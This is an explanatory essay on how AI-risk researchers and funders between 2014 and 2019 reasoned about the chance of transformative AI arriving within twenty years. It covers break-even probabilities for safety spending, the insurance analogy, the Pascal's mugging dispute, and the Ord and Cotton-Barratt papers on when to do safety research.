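# Acting on a chance of transformative AI within twenty years instead of a best-guess arrival date, 2014 to 2019

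## Arrival years and the probability of arrival within a period

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually give a year, such as 2040 or 2045, by which machines will match people. Between 2014 and 2019, a number of philosophers, researchers and funders who worried about such machines began to argue instead about the chance that the machines would arrive within the next ten or twenty years. The best-known estimate comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American grantmaker, which in 2016 put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. A person can accept that estimate and still think transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by mid-century.

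A forecaster has to define what counts as the arrival of transformative AI and then produce an arrival distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among all possible dates and "never". People seldom write out the whole distribution and instead quote one number from it. This may be the median date, by which they think arrival is 50% likely; the 10% year, by which they think it is 10% likely; or the probability of arrival within a window, such as the next twenty years. The early tail is the part of the distribution that falls in the next ten or twenty years.

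Some forecasts are also conditional. *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), summarises surveys in which respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their answers therefore overstate the unconditional chance of arrival, by an amount that depends on how likely they thought a war or a collapse was.

### The target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual subject of expert surveys, is a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such terms draw attention to systems that are human-like or very general.

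Transformative AI is a looser idea. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for Open Philanthropy as AI that brings a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of these ways:

- it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a change;
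- it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages;
- it is itself the main driver of such a change, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition of transformative AI is strict about the effects AI must have but loose about the abilities it needs. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most readers took the term to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" that business people talk about, which is far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

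If everything that meets a strict target also meets a looser one, the looser target can't be met after the strict one, so it is at least as likely to be met by any given date. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. It might speed up science enough to count as transformative and still be unable to do most jobs.

Karnofsky claimed only that HLMI would probably count as transformative AI, and some HLMI might not. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) tried to define HLMI precisely, as a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine near that cost limit would fail Karnofsky's clause on jobs, though it might still qualify through science.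 Muehlhauser also noted that someone interested in the labour market might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations, a year of training and the same cost as a human worker. Published forecasts rarely specify any of this, he added, so two people who both name 2040 may have very different machines in mind.

### Three people with the same median

Suppose that Anna, Boris and Clara have settled on a target, and that all three put the median date 40 years from now.

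Anna thinks transformative AI depends on a discovery. She gives the discovery the same chance of coming each year, however many years have passed without it. For the probability of arrival within 40 years to be one half, the yearly chance must be about 1.7%. Her probability of arrival within 20 years is 1 − (1/2)^(20/40), or about 29%.

Boris has a rough idea of how hard the problem is and thinks he may be wrong by some factor in either direction. His distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.5. This gives about a two-in-three chance that the wait is between 24 and 66 years. Twenty years is half his median of 40 years, which puts it 1.39 standard deviations below the middle of the curve (ln(1/2) ÷ 0.5 = −1.39). The probability of arrival within 20 years is therefore about 8%.

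Clara treats AI as a large engineering project with a schedule. Her distribution for the arrival date is a bell curve in years, with a standard deviation of 10. Arrival within 20 years would be two standard deviations early, so its probability is about 2%.

| | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Years until 10% likely | Years until 50% likely | Years until 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
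| Anna (constant yearly chance) | 16% | 29% | 6 | 40 | 133 |
| Boris (lognormal, sigma 0.5) | 0.3% | 8% | 21 | 40 | 76 |
| Clara (normal, standard deviation 10) | 0.1% | 2% | 27 | 40 | 53 |

If a forecast's median arrival date is 40 years away, the chance of arrival within twenty years can be anywhere from zero to 50%. Someone deciding whether to begin a fifteen-year research programme now, so as to have results before transformative AI arrives, needs to know whether that chance is 29% or 2%. Forecasts with the same median can differ by this much.

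Someone can seem more sceptical than Boris because their median is later, and still give a higher chance of arrival within the next twenty years. A person who reasons as Anna does, but with a yearly chance of only 0.53%, has a median about 132 years away and gives a 10% chance for the next twenty years. A person who thinks it 60% likely that such machines will never exist has no median date, but may also give a 10% chance for the next twenty years.

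The curves in the example reflect a real disagreement about how AI will come about. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of labour and money, from progress by insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Mathematicians seldom try to date a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because nobody knows how to predict an insight. Clara's narrow curve makes sense only if AI will come from grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that people who argued from the growth of computing power often did not show that it would.

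A wider distribution doesn't necessarily put more probability on early dates, however, because someone could stretch Clara's curve towards later dates only. Bostrom thought the surveyed experts gave too little weight to late arrival, but he still allowed a "non-trivial chance" of arrival considerably before mid-century. Those are separate judgements, and the one about early arrival needs its own support.

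### How the question stood in 2014

Public discussion was still about the year AI would arrive. *When Will AI Be Created?*, Muehlhauser's May 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected several predictions. The journalist Kevin Drum expected machines as smart as humans by 2040, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi expected them to do all human work, or a very large share of it, by 2045. The post also quoted a 2009 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, thought it obvious that self-improving AI would come within one to ten decades, while Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, found "a few thousand years" more reasonable. It seemed necessary to settle this dispute before deciding what to do. Muehlhauser wrote that people had better get to work on making AI go well if there was a good chance of it within several decades, but that they could attend to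 other things if they could be fairly confident it was thousands of years off.

Attempts to settle it went poorly. Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. To make these comparable, Armstrong reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint where a predictor gave a range and the 50% year where there was one. This discarded the spread, which is what distinguishes Anna from Clara.

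Predicted arrival dates for AI varied widely, and were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found much less support for the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

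They also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how a predictor had arrived at a date, not whether the predictor was an expert. When Armstrong redid the count with better categories, the groups differed, but predictions still clustered 10 to 25 years ahead, with 54% of those by AGI researchers, 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers in that range.

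The old joke that AI is always twenty years away has some truth to it. Bostrom wrote that the expected date had been receding by one year per year since the 1940s. He suggested that two decades appeals to forecasters because it is near enough to get attention, far enough off to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe, and about as long as the rest of a forecaster's career. Muehlhauser eyeballed a chart of published predictions and saw a similar drift. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will come say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems to need a visible path and a later one seems overconfident.

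The joke doesn't fit everyone. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists for a 1973 paper, the most common answer was more than 50 years, according to MIRI. Where the joke does fit, the run of failed dates is good evidence that the forecasters didn't know when AI would arrive, but poor evidence that it is far off.

There were few better arguments that might have broken the deadlock. Estimates of how much computation the human brain performs differed by many orders of magnitude, so extrapolating computer speed to "brain-equivalent" hardware could give almost any date, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Katja Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, looked for actual analyses of the question and found only a few, although she had set a low bar for what counted as analysis. Forecasters also lacked the feedback that usually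 corrects bad forecasting, since nobody in 2014 could score a prediction about 2045.

Muehlhauser occasionally changed someone's mind about one component of a forecast, such as how to interpret past failures, but the person's overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that his own estimate might be just as unresponsive. If people's dates did not depend on the reasons they gave, arguing about those reasons could not bring the dates closer together.

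### From dates to bounds

Some writers had already stopped defending a particular arrival year. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which many readers could take for a prediction. In a March 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033, which put his median arrival date after the period the paper discussed. He wrote that people should still take the possibility of arrival within that period seriously.

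Muehlhauser's 2013 post for MIRI ended with bounds instead of a date. He argued that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. The second bound implies at least a 30% chance within a century, but together the two allow any probability from zero to just under 70% for the next twenty years. His 2015 estimate for HLMI, a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years, also leaves the twenty-year probability unclear. If he had split the remaining 30% evenly, 15% would fall within ten years, yet in the same piece he confidently predicted no HLMI in that time. He called the interval unstable and thought he might well say 15 to 90 years if asked again. Ranges like these are an improvement on single years, but they still don't give the probability of arrival within twenty years, which near-term plans need.

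Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty", which *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. AI timing in 2014 easily met the first two conditions. In such cases, RAND recommends giving up the "predict-then-act" approach and looking for policies that hold up across many plausible futures and can be adjusted as information comes in.

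A claim like "at least 10% within twenty years" is still a prediction, and people who cannot agree on a distribution may not agree on its early tail. But it requires less agreement than a date does. Anna and the sceptic with the 132-year median can both accept it. Boris's probability is two points too low, but this may not matter, because the probability at which an action becomes worth taking, its break-even probability, depends on the action. A cheap precaution against a very large loss may be worth taking at 2%, while an expensive one may not be worth taking at 29%.

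Whether a probability of arrival within a period guides action better than a best-guess date depends on how people use it and on what it leaves unspecified. A 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years may be concentrated in the first five years or in the last five. The other 90% may be mostly on arrival soon after the period ends, on arrival a century later, or on no arrival at all. Someone choosing between work that produces results quickly and work that takes a generation would choose differently in each case.

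## The 2015 insurance argument: when a small probability justifies spending

Someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive can still ask whether a precaution is worth its price. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) justifies safety research by comparing it to insuring a house. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist. The comparison appears word for word in their draft of 23 January 2015, which has the same title.

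The first part of the paper lists short-term research on the economics of automation, on law and ethics, and on making software do what its designers intend. The second part concerns systems that would learn as broadly as humans and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues thought a modest investment in additional research was already justified if researchers had some chance of building such systems in the foreseeable future. They wrote that "this probability need not be high, merely non-negligible", just as a non-negligible chance of fire justifies a modest investment in home insurance.

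One example of the additional research is verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has certain properties. Engineers can already do this for some ordinary software. Russell and colleagues wanted to extend it to systems that rewrite themselves, perhaps many times. This is harder because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system can't be used in the obvious way to prove that a similar system can be trusted. They used the insurance argument to support a fairly cheap programme of work for computer scientists and mathematicians, not to argue for slowing AI down. Their short-term research didn't depend on the argument, since a self-driving car needs reliable software whether or not human-level AI is coming.

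Russell and colleagues did not give a probability or a number of years. They argued that few people could confidently call the chance negligible, and cited eminent scientists who had ruled out a technology too soon. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Two famous mistakes don't show how often such dismissals are wrong, and many confident promises about AI have also failed. The examples are a good reason not to put the chance at one in a million on an expert's word, but they are no help in deciding whether it is 1% or 20%.

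The paper accompanied an open letter of the same name (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Galef (2015) announced the letter for the institute on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. The letter recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, but it contains no probability and no mention of insurance, so a signature is poor evidence that the signatory accepted the argument. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, one signatory, Elon Musk, announced a donation of $10 million for research grants on 15 January, which gives some idea of what a "modest investment" meant in practice.

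### The break-even probability

Russell and colleagues did no arithmetic, but their reasoning has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the relevant kind of AI arrives within some window, L the expected loss if it does arrive, r the share of that loss that a measure would remove, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

and its break-even probability is therefore C / (r × L). L is an average over good and bad outcomes. Someone who thinks that arrival has a one-in-five chance of doing $50 trillion of damage, and otherwise does none, should set L at $10 trillion. Dollars are only a convenient unit here, and lives would do as well.

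The rule is much older than the worry about AI. Meteorologists use a version of it, called the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. If rain would cost the organiser of an outdoor party $1,000, and hiring a tent for $200 would prevent the whole loss (so r is 1), the organiser should hire the tent whenever the chance of rain is above 20%.

Doctors use the same reasoning when they aren't sure a patient has a disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the treatment threshold to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model, which compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating. Suppose the patient has the disease with probability p, and treatment brings a sick patient a benefit B and does a healthy one harm H. Treatment is worth giving when p × B is greater than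 (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is H / (H + B). The formula for AI is the same, with H as the money wasted if AI doesn't arrive (C) and B as the net gain if it does (r × L − C). Substituting these gives C / (r × L).

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing the patient first. This gave them two probability thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and harms, so no single threshold applies to disease in general. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

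The same goes for AI. A $10 million research programme that would avert $1 billion of expected loss if AI arrived breaks even at a 1% chance of arrival. At 10%, it averts $100 million on average, ten times its cost. A $1 billion measure with the same effect, such as paying companies to leave some systems unbuilt, breaks even only at 100%, and at 10% it returns ten cents on the dollar. A funder who believes the chance is 10% should pay for the research and refuse the other measure. The probability needed to justify acting on AI therefore depends on what the measure costs and how much loss it would avert.

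Under the formula, a disagreement about timing affects the decision only at some prices. Anna, Boris and Clara, the three forecasters with the same median, put the chance of arrival within twenty years at 29%, 8% and 2%. All three should fund the $10 million programme, and none should fund the $1 billion measure. They will disagree about something that averts $1 billion of loss only if it costs between $20 million, the most Clara should pay, and $290 million, the most Anna should pay.

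The formula simplifies the decision in at least two ways. It ignores other uses of the money, so a measure can be worth its cost without being the best thing to fund. If a foundation's other grants return $5 for every dollar, the research programme must match that return, which raises its break-even probability from 1% to 5%. The formula also compares acting now only with never acting, which leaves out the option of waiting that two Oxford papers of the time discussed.

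The other simplification is to treat r as fixed, when it depends on when AI arrives. Suppose that a 10% chance is spread evenly over twenty years, and that the research programme produces nothing useful for the first fifteen. The programme can then help only if AI arrives in the last five years, which has a probability of 2.5%. The $10 million programme still clears the threshold, but by much less. But its results might be just as useful if AI arrived in thirty years, and a twenty-year window leaves out that benefit. The probability for a window is an adequate guide when a measure clears the threshold easily, but in closer cases the funder needs to know more about how the probability is spread over time.

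### How far safety research resembles insurance

Fire insurers can estimate p and L from records of many houses and fires. No such record exists for the arrival of human-level AI, so a funder worried about it in 2015 had to rely on judgement alone. Even the losses that present-day AI causes are difficult for insurers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that these losses are mounting and that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, while others see a business opportunity. Insurers can at least learn from these losses, because they have begun to happen.

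A more serious difference concerns r. A fire policy pays an agreed sum after the fire, so the homeowner knows roughly what share of the loss it will cover. Safety research pays nothing after a catastrophe. Its value depends on making one less likely or less severe, which is closer to building in brick. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece by Trout, Dattani and Kvist that favours insuring AI, points out that insurance and prevention can go together. The fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 also encouraged brick construction and spread fire-prevention practices. But people in Philadelphia had seen both wooden and brick houses in fires, whereas in 2015 nobody had seen the kind of AI that the research was supposed to make safe.

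Suppose that L is $10 trillion and a funder is considering $10 million of research, the size of Musk's donation. At a 10% chance of arrival, the research is worth its cost if it removes one part in 100,000 of the loss. At a 1% chance, it has to remove one part in 10,000. Both thresholds seem easy to meet, which is a large part of the insurance argument's appeal, but r is very uncertain. It might be one part in a hundred or one part in a million, and someone who thinks AI will look nothing like the software researchers study today may put it at zero. It could even be negative, if the research helped developers build dangerous systems sooner. Reasonable people can differ over r by a factor of a thousand or more, whereas Anna and Clara differ over p by a factor of about fifteen. Better forecasts of when AI will arrive would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about the research's value unresolved.

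Home insurance is also a losing bet in money terms. Suppose fire destroys one house in 2,000 each year and a house is worth $400,000. The expected loss is $200 a year, and an insurer might charge $300 to cover its staff as well. In dollars, the policy fails the test p × r × L > C. People buy it anyway because losing a home is far more than 1,300 times as bad for them as losing $300. A funder may similarly think a catastrophe would be worse than its dollar cost suggests, which is a reason to use a higher value for L in the same formula.

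### Whether "non-negligible" has a floor

In the house example, people insure against a loss with a probability of one in 2,000, so "non-negligible" must include probabilities as low as that. Russell and colleagues didn't say what probability would be too low to count. If L is large enough, the break-even probability is almost zero, and the argument seems to justify spending money on nearly anything.

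Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, encountered this kind of reasoning in the summer of 2015 at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reports that several people there called global poverty a "rounding error" beside the risk from AI. They drew on Bostrom's estimate that as many as 10^52 people might live in the future if humanity spread between the stars and learned to run minds on computers. With that many lives at stake, they reasoned, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any good anyone could do for people alive today.

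Matthews objected that nobody knows how small the reduction in risk is. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 lives on average, or by around 10^-65, which would save about a ten-trillionth of a life. The donation saves one expected life if it lowers the risk by 10^-52, and no evidence about AI research could show whether the actual reduction is larger or smaller than that.

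Matthews also thought the reasoning would justify absurd conclusions. He imagined a wizard who claims that humanity will go extinct unless someone gives him $10 for a spell, in a passage reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021). By that reasoning, anyone who grants even a minuscule chance that the wizard is telling the truth, and multiplies it by 10^52 lives, ought to pay. Philosophers know this problem from *Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God, but the mugging needs only a very large finite stake. The Alignment Forum entry *Pascal's Mugging* describes a version in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill more people than ordinary notation can express.

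Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied within days. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander (2015) agreed that the mugging is a shaky argument, but he said that people worried about AI didn't depend on it or use it very often, though Matthews had heard it repeatedly at the conference. He mainly objected to the smaller of the two numbers, which he put at 10^-66. For comparison, he imagined a researcher who wins the lottery twice in a row and then, in one particular second during an election that ends in a tie, is carried off by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. He multiplied the odds of these events and got 10^-65. He argued that nobody can seriously think a donation to AI research is less likely to help than that.

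His comparison is a good reply to someone who keeps adding zeroes until they get the answer they want, but it doesn't show that 10^-17 or any other number is correct. Someone can also reach a very small figure without believing in anything so improbable. A donation may have one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe and almost the same chance of causing one, for instance by speeding up a race between developers. The net effect could then be far smaller than one in a million, or even negative. Comparing improbable events can't rule this out, because the net effect depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely.

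About a week later, Alexander addressed readers who gave human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century. In experiments, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time, and people who claim one-in-a-million certainty are wrong about 5% of the time. To deserve such confidence about AI, a forecaster would have to be able to make a million comparable predictions about technology and get only one wrong. Alexander allowed for cases where a good model supports the number, as with a lottery, but nobody has such a model for the next century of AI. This sets a rough lower limit on what counts as "non-negligible", because a person without a good model of AI progress shouldn't put arrival this century at one in a million. The argument doesn't establish a probability of 10%, or any probability for a window as short as twenty years.

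Alexander's first reply is about the chance that one donation changes what happens, and his second is about p, the chance that AI arrives. The first chance is always smaller, usually much smaller. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next twenty years and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that safety research as a whole would prevent one such catastrophe in ten, and that one researcher does a thousandth of the work. The chance that this researcher prevents a catastrophe is then about one in a million (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001). In 2016 Karnofsky denied that acting on his 10% was a Pascal's mugging, but a high probability of arrival doesn't by itself answer Matthews, who doubted the effect of the donation. Answering him also requires an estimate of r that doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

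In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong to dismiss AI in 2015. He had been sceptical partly because banks and insurers were not preparing for a shock from AI, and he now thinks they are worse at prediction than he had supposed. He doesn't return to the mugging. He mentions people he met at the conference who went on to do influential work, such as Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Their careers are some evidence that early work on AI safety could have a large effect. But he picked them out because they had succeeded, and an influential career doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe less likely.

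### The dispute over tiny probabilities

The simplest reply to the wizard is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two objections to this. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it depends on how someone describes the risk, because a one-in-100 chance per century is also a one-in-5.2-billion chance per minute. Likewise, if the yearly chance is constant, a 10% chance of AI within twenty years is about one in 70,000 a day. The break-even formula avoids this problem as long as the costs and the probability cover the same period.

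A cut-off can also rule out a project for each member of a group while allowing it for the group as a whole. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* points out that one person might have to turn down a project because their chance of success is too small, while 100 people considering it together should go ahead because their chance is about 100 times higher. In the example above, the single researcher's chance is one in a million and the whole field's is one in a thousand, so a cut-off at one in 100,000 would rule out the work for every researcher but not for the field.

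Another proposal is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some number of lives, further lives add almost nothing. The wizard then has too little to offer. But someone close to the ceiling would hardly care whether a disaster killed a billion people or a trillion, which is hard to accept. One can instead keep value unlimited and become more suspicious as the stakes rise, because a stranger is less likely to control the fate of 10^52 people than of ten. This deals with muggers fairly well. Applied to AI research, it means that the case has to rest on evidence that the research works, and the size of the future adds nothing to it.

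Some philosophers accept expected value even for the tiniest probabilities, because the alternatives have serious problems too. Suppose a funder is certain to save a million lives and can exchange that certainty for a 99.9% chance of saving a billion. The exchange looks good, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the number of lives by a thousand and the probability by 0.999. After 20,000 exchanges, the funder has about a two in a billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and will almost certainly save nobody. To avoid this, the funder must at some point refuse a thousandfold gain for a trivial drop in probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Philosophers have not agreed on which of these conclusions to accept.

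A funder with $10 million for AI research can usually proceed without settling whether to ignore very small probabilities. If the money has one chance in several thousand of preventing a catastrophe, any cut-off that excludes it would also rule out many ordinary precautions, such as wearing a seat belt on a short drive. If the chance is closer to 10^-17, the case for the grant depends entirely on the answer. The funder therefore needs a defensible estimate of this chance, r, and in 2015 hardly anyone had tried to produce one.

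## Work now or work later: the Oxford papers of 2014 and 2015

A research programme can exceed its break-even probability and still be worth more if it starts in fifteen years, when people have a better idea of the kind of AI they are dealing with. Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined this question of timing for existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that most direct research on a distant risk should wait. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that the chance of early arrival is a reason to do some of it at once.

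### Ord's reasons for and against early work

Ord's reason for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about time, so they see distant threats less clearly. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find out that AI was not the most serious risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases, she could have achieved more by working later, with better information.

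Other kinds of work are more valuable if people do them early. One is setting a course. If a movement is training specialists in a single risk when it needs people with more general skills, the mistake does more harm with every year of delay. Another is self-improvement, such as taking a degree at the start of a career or making an organisation less likely to collapse. Ord counts only lasting improvements that take little effort to maintain.

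Growth also favours an early start. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow faster than that, because some recruits will recruit others, and Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. He added that growing too fast could change a movement's values or break it up, and that growth levels off once the most interested people have joined.

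Ord's last reason for starting early is "serial depth", meaning that some work has to happen in sequence, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If safety research needs a long chain of discoveries, hiring more people at the end won't make up for a late start. He was least sure of this reason, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

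He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly setting a course and building capacity, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks was less than a tenth as valuable now as it would be later, while work on growth or direction was ten times as valuable now as later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold its members.

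Ord applied this to AI using median dates. In a survey of 174 experts, the median answer for when human-level AI would be 50% likely was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers, so he estimated that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. But Anna, whose median date is 40 years away, still gives a 29% chance of arrival within twenty years. If she follows Ord's schedule and AI arrives within those twenty years, much of the research she left for later will never happen. Ord later added a note to his essay crediting Cotton-Barratt with a major further reason for early research, which is that it hedges against AI arriving early.

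### Cotton-Barratt's model

The model begins with a problem whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten. In an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggested assuming that every doubling of the total effort is equally likely to solve such a problem. If making AI safe takes between 10 and 100,000 person-years, going from 100 person-years to 200 is as likely to succeed as going from 2,000 to 4,000, although it takes a twentieth of the work. The returns are logarithmic, and the chance that z person-years are enough is ln(z/10) ÷ ln(10,000). One more person-year raises that chance by about 1/(9.2 × z), so each adds less than the one before.

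The date of arrival is also uncertain, and people will do more work if they have more time. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, after 100 person-years of safety work, and a 50% chance of arriving late, after 2,000. In the remaining 40% of cases it doesn't arrive in the period at all, and the work makes no difference. Leaving out the factor of 9.2, which is the same throughout, one more person-year is worth

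- 0.1 / 100 = 0.001 from the chance of early arrival;
- 0.5 / 2,000 = 0.00025 from the chance of late arrival.

Early arrival is a fifth as likely as late arrival but gets four times the weight, so a year of research that would be equally useful in both cases gets 80% of its expected value from the chance of early arrival. Assuming the same amounts of work, early arrival has the greater weight as long as its probability is above 2.5%. A funder can use this threshold to choose between two kinds of safety work, but not to decide whether safety work is better than, say, malaria nets.

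The extra weight applies only to the next person-year of work. If people aimed more research at early arrival, so that 400 person-years were ready by then, one more would add 0.1/400, or 0.00025, the same as in the late case. The two totals, 400 and 2,000, would then be proportional to the two probabilities. So in this model work should eventually be divided in proportion to probability, and early arrival deserves extra attention only until it has its share.

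Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as the next twenty years and "later" as the five decades after that. He added a factor for nearsightedness, since it is easier to see what would help if AI comes soon. He then asked researchers at the institute for estimates. Eight estimated the ratio of the probabilities after a discussion, and he collected five estimates of each of the other quantities without discussion.

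| Quantity | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival soon ÷ probability of arrival later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon ÷ relevance if later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work done if AI comes later ÷ total if soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done on the later problem ÷ work on the soon problem | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

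Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one. The estimates vary too widely to put much trust in this result. The ratio is about 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every quantity and about 150 with the highest.

This calculation assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it will still be 1% higher in forty years than it would have been. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is 100 person-years or 2,000, so early arrival loses the advantage it had from being neglected. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and the amounts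 of work already done, which give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about half as much again as work on the soon problem.

He expected the truth to lie between these results. He took them as good evidence that neither kind of work is worth hundreds of times more than the other, and as weak evidence that people should pay more attention to early arrival. He also suspected that people would neglect early arrival without a correction. If the chance of AI arriving soon is 1%, then in most of the other 99% of cases it will look in hindsight as if there had never been any chance, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish.

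### When waiting is better

The worked example can also compare research now with research later. Suppose a funder can pay for a year of research now, which helps whenever AI arrives, or save the money for a year of research later, which helps only if AI arrives late. If the research is equally good either way, doing it now is worth 0.00125 and waiting is worth 0.00025. Research now is therefore better unless nearsightedness removes at least four-fifths of its value. If Ord was right that research now is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, waiting is at least twice as good.

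Nearsightedness may reduce the value of today's research much less if AI arrives early, however, because AI that arrives in ten years will probably resemble today's software more than AI that arrives in fifty will. Suppose today's research keeps half its value if AI comes early and a tenth if it comes late. Doing it now is then worth 0.000525, about twice as much as waiting. The choice therefore depends heavily on how well present research would apply to AI that arrives early, which Ord's single figure of a tenth doesn't settle.

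Recruitment can do better than either. A year of recruiting that produces nothing in time for early arrival is still worth more than a year of fully effective research now if it leads to more than five years of later research. Ord's estimate of a hundred is well above that. The hedge against early arrival is a stronger argument for doing research now for someone who is good at research and poor at recruiting than for the movement as a whole.

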